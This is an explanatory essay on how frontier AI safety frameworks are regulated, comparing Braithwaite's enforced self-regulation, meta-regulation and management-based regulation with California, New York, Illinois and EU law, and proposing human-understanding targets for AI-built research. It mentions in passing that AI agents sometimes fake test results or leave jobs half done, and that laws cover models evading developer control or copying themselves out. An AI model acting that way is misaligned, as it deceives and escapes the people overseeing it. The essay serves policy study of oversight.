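# Enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation of frontier AI safety frameworks: who should decide how well humans must understand AI development

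## Company-written safety rules and the decline of human review

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, write many of their own safety rules. The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require the larger developers to publish one and follow it. Over the same few years, AI systems have taken over most of the programming at these companies and a growing part of the research, and some of the people in charge of that work say they no longer read it. These changes raise the question of whether the law should require each developer to set its own standard for how well its staff must understand what AI has built for them.

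### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe abilities a model might develop that would make severe harm more likely. The company tests its models against these thresholds and, if a model crosses one, applies safeguards it committed to in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk assessments.) A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI then withholds the model from release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and keeps it under suitable security controls during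 development. A further level, "Critical", covers dangers with no ready precedent. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied a safety threshold it had written, weighing the evidence and choosing the response itself. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), preliminary evidence suggested that a model named Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack, and OpenAI restricted work on it to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training runs OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2 percent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. The threshold therefore reduced training on Astra-class models much more than it reduced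 training overall.

METR proposed company-written safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more have since joined. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies are more alike in outline than in substance. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, eight state conditions under which the company would halt development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. METR said in a footnote to the March 2025 edition of its survey that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk, so each company has had to decide that for itself. California now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but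 developers still define the thresholds.

### How much of the work AI now does

When Anthropic published its first policy, people wrote nearly all of its code. Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The other leading developers are in a similar position. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code.

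The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality, but the added quantity still makes more work for reviewers. Anthropic expects that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will become the bottleneck in AI development, which gives a company competing with rivals a reason to do less of it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they are merged. Less human review need not make the code worse. Anthropic found in a retrospective analysis that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, all of which its engineers had missed.

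AI is taking on more research work, as it has with programming, though research is some way behind. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures on how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and how it divides its computing power. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from 1 percent in March, and that AI collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise,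 correct and approve the work without understanding the result.

About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company says that it screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Such screening can stop a harmful action, but it doesn't show whether anyone understands the combined effect of the permitted ones.

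OpenAI's figures show the same trend. Until June 2026, its agents ran for less total time than the people in its research organisation worked. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In November the company reported that agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success rates varied widely around this average. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

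Most of these numbers come from the companies themselves, but METR has also investigated Anthropic from outside, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and adds that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

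The investigation also showed that whether a company's threshold has been crossed can depend on who interprets it. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

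### What staff say about their own grasp of the work

Some people who direct this work describe losing track of it. Anthropic quotes an unnamed employee describing days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven research. Selsam adds, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

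These are individuals' remarks and don't show how common the experience is. No frontier developer publishes a measure of how well its staff understand the work that AI does for them. The public record of open-source AI projects is a partial substitute, because anyone can see who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the period up to June 2026, across projects from 224 organisations. For code changes with no detectable AI use, the share that a second person reviewed held steady at about 80 percent, but comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 percent of the early-2024 rate. For changes that showed traces of AI, comments fell to 36 percent of that rate. This looks like declining attention, though cleaner code would also draw fewer comments, and open-source habits may differ from those inside a frontier company.

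### Understanding the process and understanding the model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI research as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by checking AI output for errors. A person who approves a change without understanding it only appears to control it. Automation can reduce understanding in several ways. Researchers who do less hands-on work lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot a mistake, a company may employ fewer of them, and those who remain have more to check.

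Using AI agents can also help human review. Agents leave far more complete logs of their work than a human colleague would, and they free up time that researchers could spend on checking or on building the next model faster. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend, without writing low-level assembly code. By that analogy, a researcher who no longer reads raw code may simply be working at a higher level. The analogy holds only as far as the lower level is reliable. Compilers, the programs that translate high-level code into machine instructions, rarely make mistakes, whereas AI agents sometimes fake a test result or leave a job half done.

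"Understanding" can also refer to two things here. One is understanding the development process, which includes the code, the experiments, and the decisions about what to change and why. The other is understanding the inner workings of the trained model, which consists of a vast set of numbers produced by that process. An engineer may be able to explain how a team altered its training data and what the tests showed afterwards, but still have no idea why the finished model flatters its users. Nobody fully understands a model's inner workings, because its behaviour emerges from training and experts cannot yet determine it by reading the code or the numbers.

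The proposal by Bodkin and colleagues separates understanding how a model was developed from understanding why it behaves as it does. They want independent auditors to hold comprehension audits, examinations in which the responsible staff explain a piece of work without AI help. Between them, the staff would need a thorough understanding of the work's design, software and process, and good familiarity with its findings. They would need to know no more about the causes of the model's behaviour than the industry generally does. This makes the standard achievable, since every developer today would fail if required to explain its model fully. It also means that a company could pass by understanding every step it took, yet be unable to explain its model's behaviour, let alone predict it.

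For now, experts can follow the code and experiments. Bodkin and colleagues are more concerned about volume, which they expect to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. Such work may come too, and Chan and colleagues mention that automated research could become hard for people to follow if, for example, its results rest on new mathematics.

### Who should set the standard

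Existing frameworks make further development conditional on properties of the models, such as dangerous capabilities or signs of misaligned behaviour. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme that requires a frontier developer to show that the responsible people understand what they are building before it may continue. A human-understanding target would fill that gap by setting the level of understanding that responsible staff must show of AI-built code, experiments or models. For example, a developer might commit to having at least one employee who can explain unaided what each change to a training run did and why the team made it.

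Scholars of regulation have studied firms that write rules of this sort for themselves since the 1980s, and they distinguish several arrangements. In voluntary self-regulation, a firm or an industry writes and polices its own rules with no legal duty to do so. In enforced self-regulation, the law makes each firm write its own rules, a public agency approves them, and breaking them is an offence. In meta-regulation, the state oversees how firms regulate themselves, focusing more on their internal systems than on their individual acts. In management-based regulation, the law requires firms to plan for, monitor and document risks, but largely lets them choose the measures.

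The frameworks of 2023 were voluntary self-regulation. A legal duty for developers to set their own human-understanding targets would belong with one of the other three types of regulation. It is open to dispute whether such a duty would give outsiders more leverage over developers or give developers the power to define adequacy. At present, a developer whose staff have stopped reading the code has broken no promise, because it never made one. A written target would give a regulator, an auditor or a court something to compare with the company's actual practice. But a company that writes its own target can set it at the level its staff already reach, or at the level they will have fallen to by next year, and then cite the law as proof that this is enough.

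## How enforced self-regulation and meta-regulation work

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, John Braithwaite (1982) proposed that firms write their own rules, with the state able to veto rules that were too lenient and prosecute firms that broke the approved ones. Braithwaite, a criminologist who studied corporate crime, drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives in fifty transnational companies. The interviews had persuaded him that large firms were often better than the government at catching their own wrongdoing. But they were less reliably willing to do it, and voluntary schemes tended to fail once compliance became expensive.

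### Braithwaite's model

The government legally requires each company to write rules suited to its own circumstances, and could punish a company that writes none more severely than one that breaks its own rules. A regulatory agency reviews the draft and either approves it, a step known as ratification, or sends it back if the rules are too lenient. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment before the agency decides. Braithwaite expected much of the drafting to be routine. Firms could copy blocks of rules from one another or adapt a model from their trade association, and a small firm could choose a standard package from the agency.

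After ratification, the company enforces the rules on itself, at its own expense, through an internal compliance group that is independent of the managers it watches. The group looks for violations and recommends discipline. If managers refuse to correct a violation or to discipline the people responsible, the group's director must report the refusal to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. Government inspectors spend most of their effort on the compliance group. They check that it is independent and tough, partly by looking at how many violators the company has disciplined and how severely, and they make occasional spot inspections to see whether the group is missing violations. Breaking the ratified rules is an offence that the agency can prosecute like any other. Braithwaite wanted the agency to focus on prosecuting companies that undermined their compliance groups.

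The design depends heavily on the compliance group, and the closest existing example showed how hard it is to get honest reports from one. From 1978 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug-testing laboratories to have a quality assurance unit that reported problems to management. Industry objected that a unit would stop being frank if the FDA could read its reports, and the agency agreed not to ask for them in routine inspections. Braithwaite proposed instead that a company could keep its compliance reports confidential only as long as it acted on them. If managers overruled the compliance group, the matter would go to the agency.

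He also wanted a compliance officer in a subsidiary to answer to a superior within the compliance group, who would decide on hiring, firing and bonuses. Some American drug companies already had something similar. Their quality control director signed a written decision on each batch of drugs, and only the company president could overrule it, also in writing. A president gains little by saving one batch and could lose a lot if it injures someone. Braithwaite conceded that no arrangement could guarantee independence, since managers can always refuse officers' travel requests or assign them bad offices.

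The drug companies' arrangement works because a single batch is a minor matter to the president. At a frontier AI developer, the compliance group might want to stop a major training run, which would matter a great deal to the chief executive, so the duty to report would be more important. If the group found that nobody on the staff could explain a run, and managers went ahead anyway, the director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution.

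### Minimum standards

The agency also needs a basis for rejecting lenient rules. In Braithwaite's model, it can ratify a company's rules only if they meet minimum standards the legislature has enacted. Legislatures tend to write platitudes, and he used coal mining to show how they could avoid doing so.

A new mining law could declare the protection in the 1977 federal statute too low and forbid the agency to approve any company's rules that did not guarantee better. It could also forbid the agency to accept the industry's present state of the art, because other countries did better. In 1974, 0.75 of every thousand underground miners in the United States died at work, compared with 0.19 in Britain. Or the law could require the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. Braithwaite added in a footnote that the law could make the performance of five of the twenty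 largest producers the standard for everyone. Those five had fewer than six lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked, while Westmoreland Coal had 21.

All of these options take the benchmark from outside the company writing the rules, so the company cannot simply adopt the level it already reaches. They also rely on things that somebody had already counted. A legislature that wanted a minimum standard for human understanding of AI-built work would have no earlier statute to improve on and, so far, no published figures to compare. It could still list criteria that every firm's rules must satisfy, as Braithwaite suggested for company accounts.

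Above the minimum, firms' rules can differ, and Braithwaite thought they often should. His argument came from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. A firm that cares only about cost will comply with a standard *s* as long as *C(s) < p × F*, where *C(s)* is the cost of complying, *p* the probability of detection and *F* the cost of detection to the firm. Tightening the standard raises *C(s)* steeply but leaves *p × F* roughly unchanged. Firms that still comply perform better than before, but more firms choose not to comply, and beyond some point the industry's overall performance gets worse. A firm with old plants stops complying at a looser standard than one that is about to build, so an agency can protect the public better by demanding more of the firm that can comply cheaply. But Braithwaite wanted a single national limit on coal dust, and thought that a mine unable to meet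 it should close.

### The accounting example

Braithwaite's main example was company accounting. Most countries required firms to report "true and fair" accounts or to use "accepted accounting standards", and could prosecute those that did not. These phrases were so vague that an accused company could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its accounting. Detailed government rules would be clearer, but no single set would suit a backyard business, a bank and a transnational manufacturer.

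Under enforced self-regulation, each company would write accounting rules that fitted its own operations and still let investors compare it with others. The agency would ratify the rules, investors could read them, and an internal audit group would work alongside the usual outside auditors. Suppose a manufacturer's rules allow it to record a sale only when the customer has received the goods, but it records December sales for goods still in its warehouse. A prosecutor would only have to show that the company broke its own rule, rather than persuade a court that the accounts were unfair.

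A law that required AI developers to maintain "adequate human understanding" would have the same weakness as the "true and fair" standard, because any developer could find an expert to testify that its staff understood enough. A ratified rule stating who must be able to explain what would be definite enough for a court to apply, but it would be worth applying only if the agency had been right to approve it.

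### Early examples of the model

Parts of this model already existed in 1982, though Braithwaite found no scheme that combined them all. Airlines wrote the operating procedures for each new route, including the flight path, approach altitude and survival equipment, and needed the national aviation authority's approval before flying it. American coal companies wrote plans for supporting their mine roofs, and a federal agency approved the plans. In a 1981 case, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company was sentenced to sixty days in prison for departing from an approved roof plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. As far as Braithwaite knew, no other executive had gone to prison for breaking rules that a company had written and the state had ratified.

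A firm can also be penalized for breaking its rules without doing any harm. Chrysler needed a certificate under the Clean Air Act to sell its cars, and it obtained one by submitting specifications that could affect emissions. It then departed from some of them. Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal limits, but a federal appeals court upheld the penalties. This principle would matter for a rule about human understanding, because a developer whose staff cannot explain a model may well have built a harmless one.

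The US Environmental Protection Agency used a looser arrangement for oil spills. Companies that produced, distributed or stored oil had to write a spill-prevention plan and risked penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from it. A professional engineer certified the plan, and the agency reviewed it only if a spill occurred. Braithwaite noted that this went further than his proposal, since the state was enforcing private rules it had never ratified. No public official had judged in advance whether the rules were strict enough.

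### The enforcement pyramid

Ten years later, *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) made enforced self-regulation part of a wider theory about when regulators should trust firms and when they should punish them. Regulators at the time mostly favoured persuasion, while most scholars of regulation favoured deterrence. Ayres and Braithwaite thought a regulator needed both, in a particular order.

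One of their arguments comes from game theory. In each encounter a firm can comply or cheat, and the regulator can cooperate or punish. Each side gains in the short run by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist John Scholz had argued that when the same firm and regulator meet repeatedly, the regulator often does best with tit for tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it when it does, and forgiving it once it complies again.

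Suppose a firm gains 5 from cheating a trusting regulator, 3 from a round of mutual cooperation and 1 from a round of mutual hostility. Over five rounds against a regulator playing tit for tat, a firm that always cheats gains 9 (5 once and 1 four times), while a firm that always cooperates gains 15. If they met only once, the firm would gain more by cheating, 5 rather than 3.

This treats the firm as caring only about money, which did not fit what Braithwaite had seen in nursing homes, mines and drug companies. Executives there also cared about their reputation and about doing the right thing, and the same person could be greedy one month and conscientious the next. Tit for tat still seemed sensible to him, because punishing first insults people who think of themselves as responsible and teaches them to resist, while executives who are after money will exploit a regulator who only persuades.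 Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with American price controls in the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey if the dishonest 5 percent faced a credible threat of punishment.

The enforcement pyramid extends tit for tat from two responses, cooperating and punishing, to a series of increasingly severe ones. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the regulator begins with persuasion. If the firm keeps refusing to comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because most of the regulator's work should be persuasion.

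A regulator may rarely use its harshest penalty, but a firm considers that penalty when deciding whether to take a polite request seriously. The threat is more credible when the regulator also has milder penalties. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air will not do so over a minor breach, and the station knows it. With a range of penalties, the agency can answer each refusal with one that the public will accept as proportionate. Raising the penalty while a firm delays also discourages stalling, since firms that can negotiate over compliance otherwise often gain by holding out for easier terms.

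The empirical support for this was thin. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies identified a group that Ayres and Braithwaite call "benign big guns", which held enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over banks or seize gold, but it relied on quiet persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that they could not tell from the data how well these agencies achieved their goals. They think the agencies' powers made persuasion work, but an agency that had grown too friendly with its industry would also leave its powers unused.

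Enforced self-regulation is one level of another pyramid, which applies to a whole industry. The government first lets the industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, then to government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to government rules with automatic punishment. The voluntary safety frameworks of 2023 were at the bottom of this pyramid. Enforced self-regulation works better if the government is clearly willing to move further up, because a firm has more reason to write strict rules when the alternative is rules written by the state. Ayres and Braithwaite did not present enforced self-regulation as the best strategy, or even as desirable in most circumstances.

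Ayres and Braithwaite also made the 1982 model more flexible. Instead of ordering every firm to write rules, an agency could publish default rules and let firms propose their own as a substitute. A default that suited most firms would save them from drafting rules. An agency could also set the default stricter than most firms need, so that any firm that wanted an easier rule would have to justify it. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend this when the people a rule protects have little power in the negotiations. If an agency set a strict default target for human understanding, a developer that wanted an easier target would have to show the agency what its staff did understand and why that was enough.

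### Tripartism

A regulator that cooperates with firms risks capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The Australian study found that agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting firms where they dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and recruited many inspectors from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions also encourage corruption and capture. Agencies have traditionally guarded against both by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion, but rotation breaks up the long relationships that make cooperation possible, and inspectors with little discretion have less to offer a firm that cooperates. The problem would be acute for an AI regulator, which would oversee only a handful of leading developers and need staff with the expertise those developers employ.

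Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a full third party to regulation. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the firm and the regulator, and can sue or prosecute the firm on the same terms as the regulator. It can have a stake in the outcome, so a trade union defending its members' safety would qualify. Most Australian states had moved in this direction on workplace safety by 1992. In the arrangement Ayres and Braithwaite describe, elected union safety representatives accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting and receive the report. If they think the inspector was wrong not to act on a violation, they can pursue it themselves.

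Firms could also capture the public-interest group. Anyone appointed to watch the group would also need watching, so Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition. Rival groups can compete for the seat, and members can vote out a representative who gets too close to the firm. For this to work, the members of all the competing groups need to know what deals have been made, and the group that holds the seat needs money for technical advisers.

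Ayres and Braithwaite say the case for tripartism is purely theoretical and call for trials. This much openness would be harder at an AI developer than at a building site, because the information could help competitors. Anthropic made this argument when it redacted METR's assessment.

### Meta-regulation

Enforced self-regulation is a specific design with a rulebook, an approval and an offence. Meta-regulation is a broader idea that specifies less about how the state should regulate. In *The Open Corporation*, Parker (2002) argued that law and regulators should pay much more attention to regulating how companies regulate themselves, in fields as different as consumer protection, sexual harassment and pollution. An efficient compliance department was not enough, because the purpose was to bring corporations under democratic control. In the chapter on meta-regulation, Parker partly blamed legal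 institutions for irresponsible companies, because those institutions had failed to make companies "open and permeable". In *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, Parker (2021) described the goal as democratic accountability for regulators as well as businesses.

A regulator that took this approach to human understanding would ask how a developer finds out that its staff have lost track of what their AI agents are doing, who can report it, whether anyone outside the company is told, and what the company changes afterwards. It might never approve a particular target for understanding. A developer with a modest target and good answers to these questions could satisfy the regulator more easily than one with an ambitious target that nobody checks.

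*Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) presents self-regulation and meta-regulation as alternatives to command and control, in which governments take away businesses' freedom to pursue their own interests by threatening sanctions. Each alternative has strengths and weaknesses that vary with the policy conditions. The paper contrasts meta-regulation with the conventional view that governments must choose between command and control and leaving businesses free.

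Scholars disagree about how much the term "meta-regulation" covers. According to *What is meta-regulation?*, a web page that introduces a book on the subject, the best-known meaning is an arrangement in which a business develops its own rules and submits them to the regulator for approval, which is very close to Braithwaite's model. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*, uses the term more broadly for any deliberate effort to induce firms to create internal regulations, and notes that some people call this management-based regulation. The broader usage can be misleading in a debate about AI law, because a government could truthfully claim to be meta-regulating developers without ever having approved or rejected anything they wrote.

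*It runs in the family* (2010) proposes that meta-regulation has many advantages over other ways of regulating firms' internal processes where there is regulatory uncertainty, or where non-compliance is common and entrenched. But realising those advantages requires a highly capable regulator, a stable agenda and a supportive political environment, a combination the paper describes as rare. AI certainly involves regulatory uncertainty, but it is much less clear that any government can meet these requirements.

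*Macro- and Micro-Level Effects* (2011) lists enforced self-regulation among the approaches that scholars re-examined after the financial crisis, because these approaches had replaced rigid rules with standards that regulators developed with industry.

### Management-based regulation

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government intervenes. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions produce outputs, some of which harm the public. Technology-based regulation applies at the acting stage and specifies which equipment or methods the firm must use. Performance-based regulation applies at the output stage and requires a result but lets the firm choose the method. Management-based regulation applies at the planning stage.

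Food safety, one of their case studies, illustrates the difference. A government worried about contaminated meat could prescribe cooking equipment and temperatures (a technology-based rule) or set a maximum level of bacteria in the finished product (a performance-based rule). Or it could require each plant to find the points in its process where contamination might occur, choose controls for those points and keep records of whether the controls worked.

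The choice of regulatory approach depends on how easily the regulator can measure results and how similar the firms are. If the regulator can measure results, a performance standard lets each firm find the cheapest way to achieve them. If results are hard to measure but the firms all work in much the same way, the regulator can identify a good method and prescribe it to everyone. Management-based regulation suits industries where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one method to fit them all. Governments have tended to use a narrower range of tools than this, and *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) lists prescribing particular technologies among the approaches they rely on most often.

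In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described management-based regulation as shifting policy discretion from the regulator to the firm. *Are management-based regulations effective?* explains that such a rule explicitly imposes neither the means nor the ends, and each firm develops its own goals and procedures. In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash call the government a "meta-regulator" that directs organisations to regulate themselves and keeps the power to oversee whether their management is adequate, which is hard to judge. Coglianese and Lazer warn that "good management" is an ambiguous standard, and that regulators end up having to intervene at several stages of production.

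Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend this approach for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*, arguing that the technology has too many uses and changes too quickly for regulators to prescribe designs or uniform tests for all of it. In addition to each firm's own plan, the law could require outside audits and, for riskier systems, a regulator's approval of the plan. If the law required approval and penalized firms for departing from their plans, the scheme would come close to Braithwaite's.

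Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian on a dark road in Arizona in 2018 while its human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. They also report that planning laws in other industries have reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness, though they caution that good results are never guaranteed. Researchers could check whether those plans had worked by measuring the pollution and counting the illnesses.

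Any of the three kinds of rule could apply to human understanding of AI development. A technology-based rule might require a person to read every change to the code that trains a model. A performance-based rule might require staff to pass a comprehension audit at a level the government sets. A management-based rule would require the developer to identify where a loss of understanding would be dangerous and set its own targets there.

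By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, the management-based rule is the natural choice for now, because developers organise their work differently and there is no established measure of understanding. But without a measure, a regulator will also struggle to tell whether a developer's plan is adequate. If comprehension audits prove to be a reliable measure, a regulator could set the required level of understanding itself, which would remove one of the main reasons for leaving that decision to developers.

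The table compares these models with voluntary self-regulation and with ordinary government rules. It leaves out the enforcement pyramid and tripartism, because a government could combine them with any of the models that have legal force.

| Model | Who writes the rule | Who approves it | What inspectors examine | What the law punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | The firm or its trade association | No public body | Whatever the firm or association chooses to check | Nothing specific to the rule |
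| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm | A public agency, applying minimum standards from the legislature | The firm's compliance group, with spot checks of its operations | Breaking the ratified rules, or failing to report that managers overruled the compliance group |
| Meta-regulation | The firm, under aims or principles set in law | Varies; some versions require a regulator's approval | The firm's systems for regulating itself | Varies with the statute |
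| Management-based regulation | The state writes the duty to plan; the firm writes the plan | Often nobody, though the law can require approval | Plans, records and whether the firm follows them | Failing to plan, keep records or carry out the plan, depending on the statute |
| Command regulation | The legislature or an agency | The legislature or an agency | The firm's conduct or its results | Breaking the government's rule |

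## How closely current AI law follows these models

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws that rely on safety frameworks written by developers. The three American laws share whole paragraphs of text. Each requires the largest developers to write and follow a framework, and lets the state penalize a developer that breaks its own. None of them has a public agency approve the framework first, so they lack the ratification step central to Braithwaite's model.

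The state laws also cover the same companies. Their main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws concern only catastrophic risk. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

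### What a framework must contain

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. Five concern how it handles models: how it sets and tests capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it responds to incidents. Four cover how it uses outside assessors, follows national and international standards, revises the framework and makes sure its staff carry it out. The tenth is catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

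The statute does not specify how low thresholds must be or how strong safeguards must be. A topic that sounds like a requirement may not be one. For example, the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but need not hire any.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act repeats the ten topics in slightly stricter wording. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff, take this to mean that frameworks must be fuller in New York. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody has yet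 tested how much detail is enough. Illinois's SB 315 uses California's wording, and its framework duty starts in January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

European law demands more. The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, starting at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), a signatory's framework should define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that no current model has reached. The company must estimate when it might build a model that surpasses its highest tier. It should also name trigger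 points, such as an amount of training compute, at which it will run further tests.

The Code adds some minimums that a company's own framework cannot lower. Kodama and Chen report that a signatory's security measures must at least defend against non-state outsiders and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. The Code also commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which holds each company to the best practice in its industry. Braithwaite would have let a legislature reject that benchmark for American coal mines because they lagged behind foreign ones, but frontier developers have no such foreign industry to learn from. Each signatory also still sets the boundaries between its own risk tiers.

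A framework can address every required topic yet commit the company to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Low scores are not surprising in a new industry, since older ones have had decades to develop these practices. But the scores suggest that a legislature that asks developers to describe their approach should expect phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found such phrases attached even to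 decisions as important as pausing development.

### Approval and revision

A Californian developer complies by publishing its framework on its website. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports about incidents and internal use, but the statute gives it no role in judging the framework.

New York goes a little further. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the Act includes no test of the framework's quality. According to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, lets the office make rules. Those rules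 may require developers to submit their frameworks. But the Act describes them as "reporting or publication requirements", and a rule letting the office reject a framework would be hard to fit under that description.

The New York office does have a veto over one small matter, the schedule for reporting on catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers in California and New York report every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. A California developer has to tell the state what schedule it has chosen, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

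In Europe, signatories supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, but they do not have to wait for its approval. The Commission assesses whether the Code as a whole is adequate. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, and warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. This arrangement is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's default rules, which a firm could replace if it justified its own, and is the closest any of the four regimes comes to ratification.

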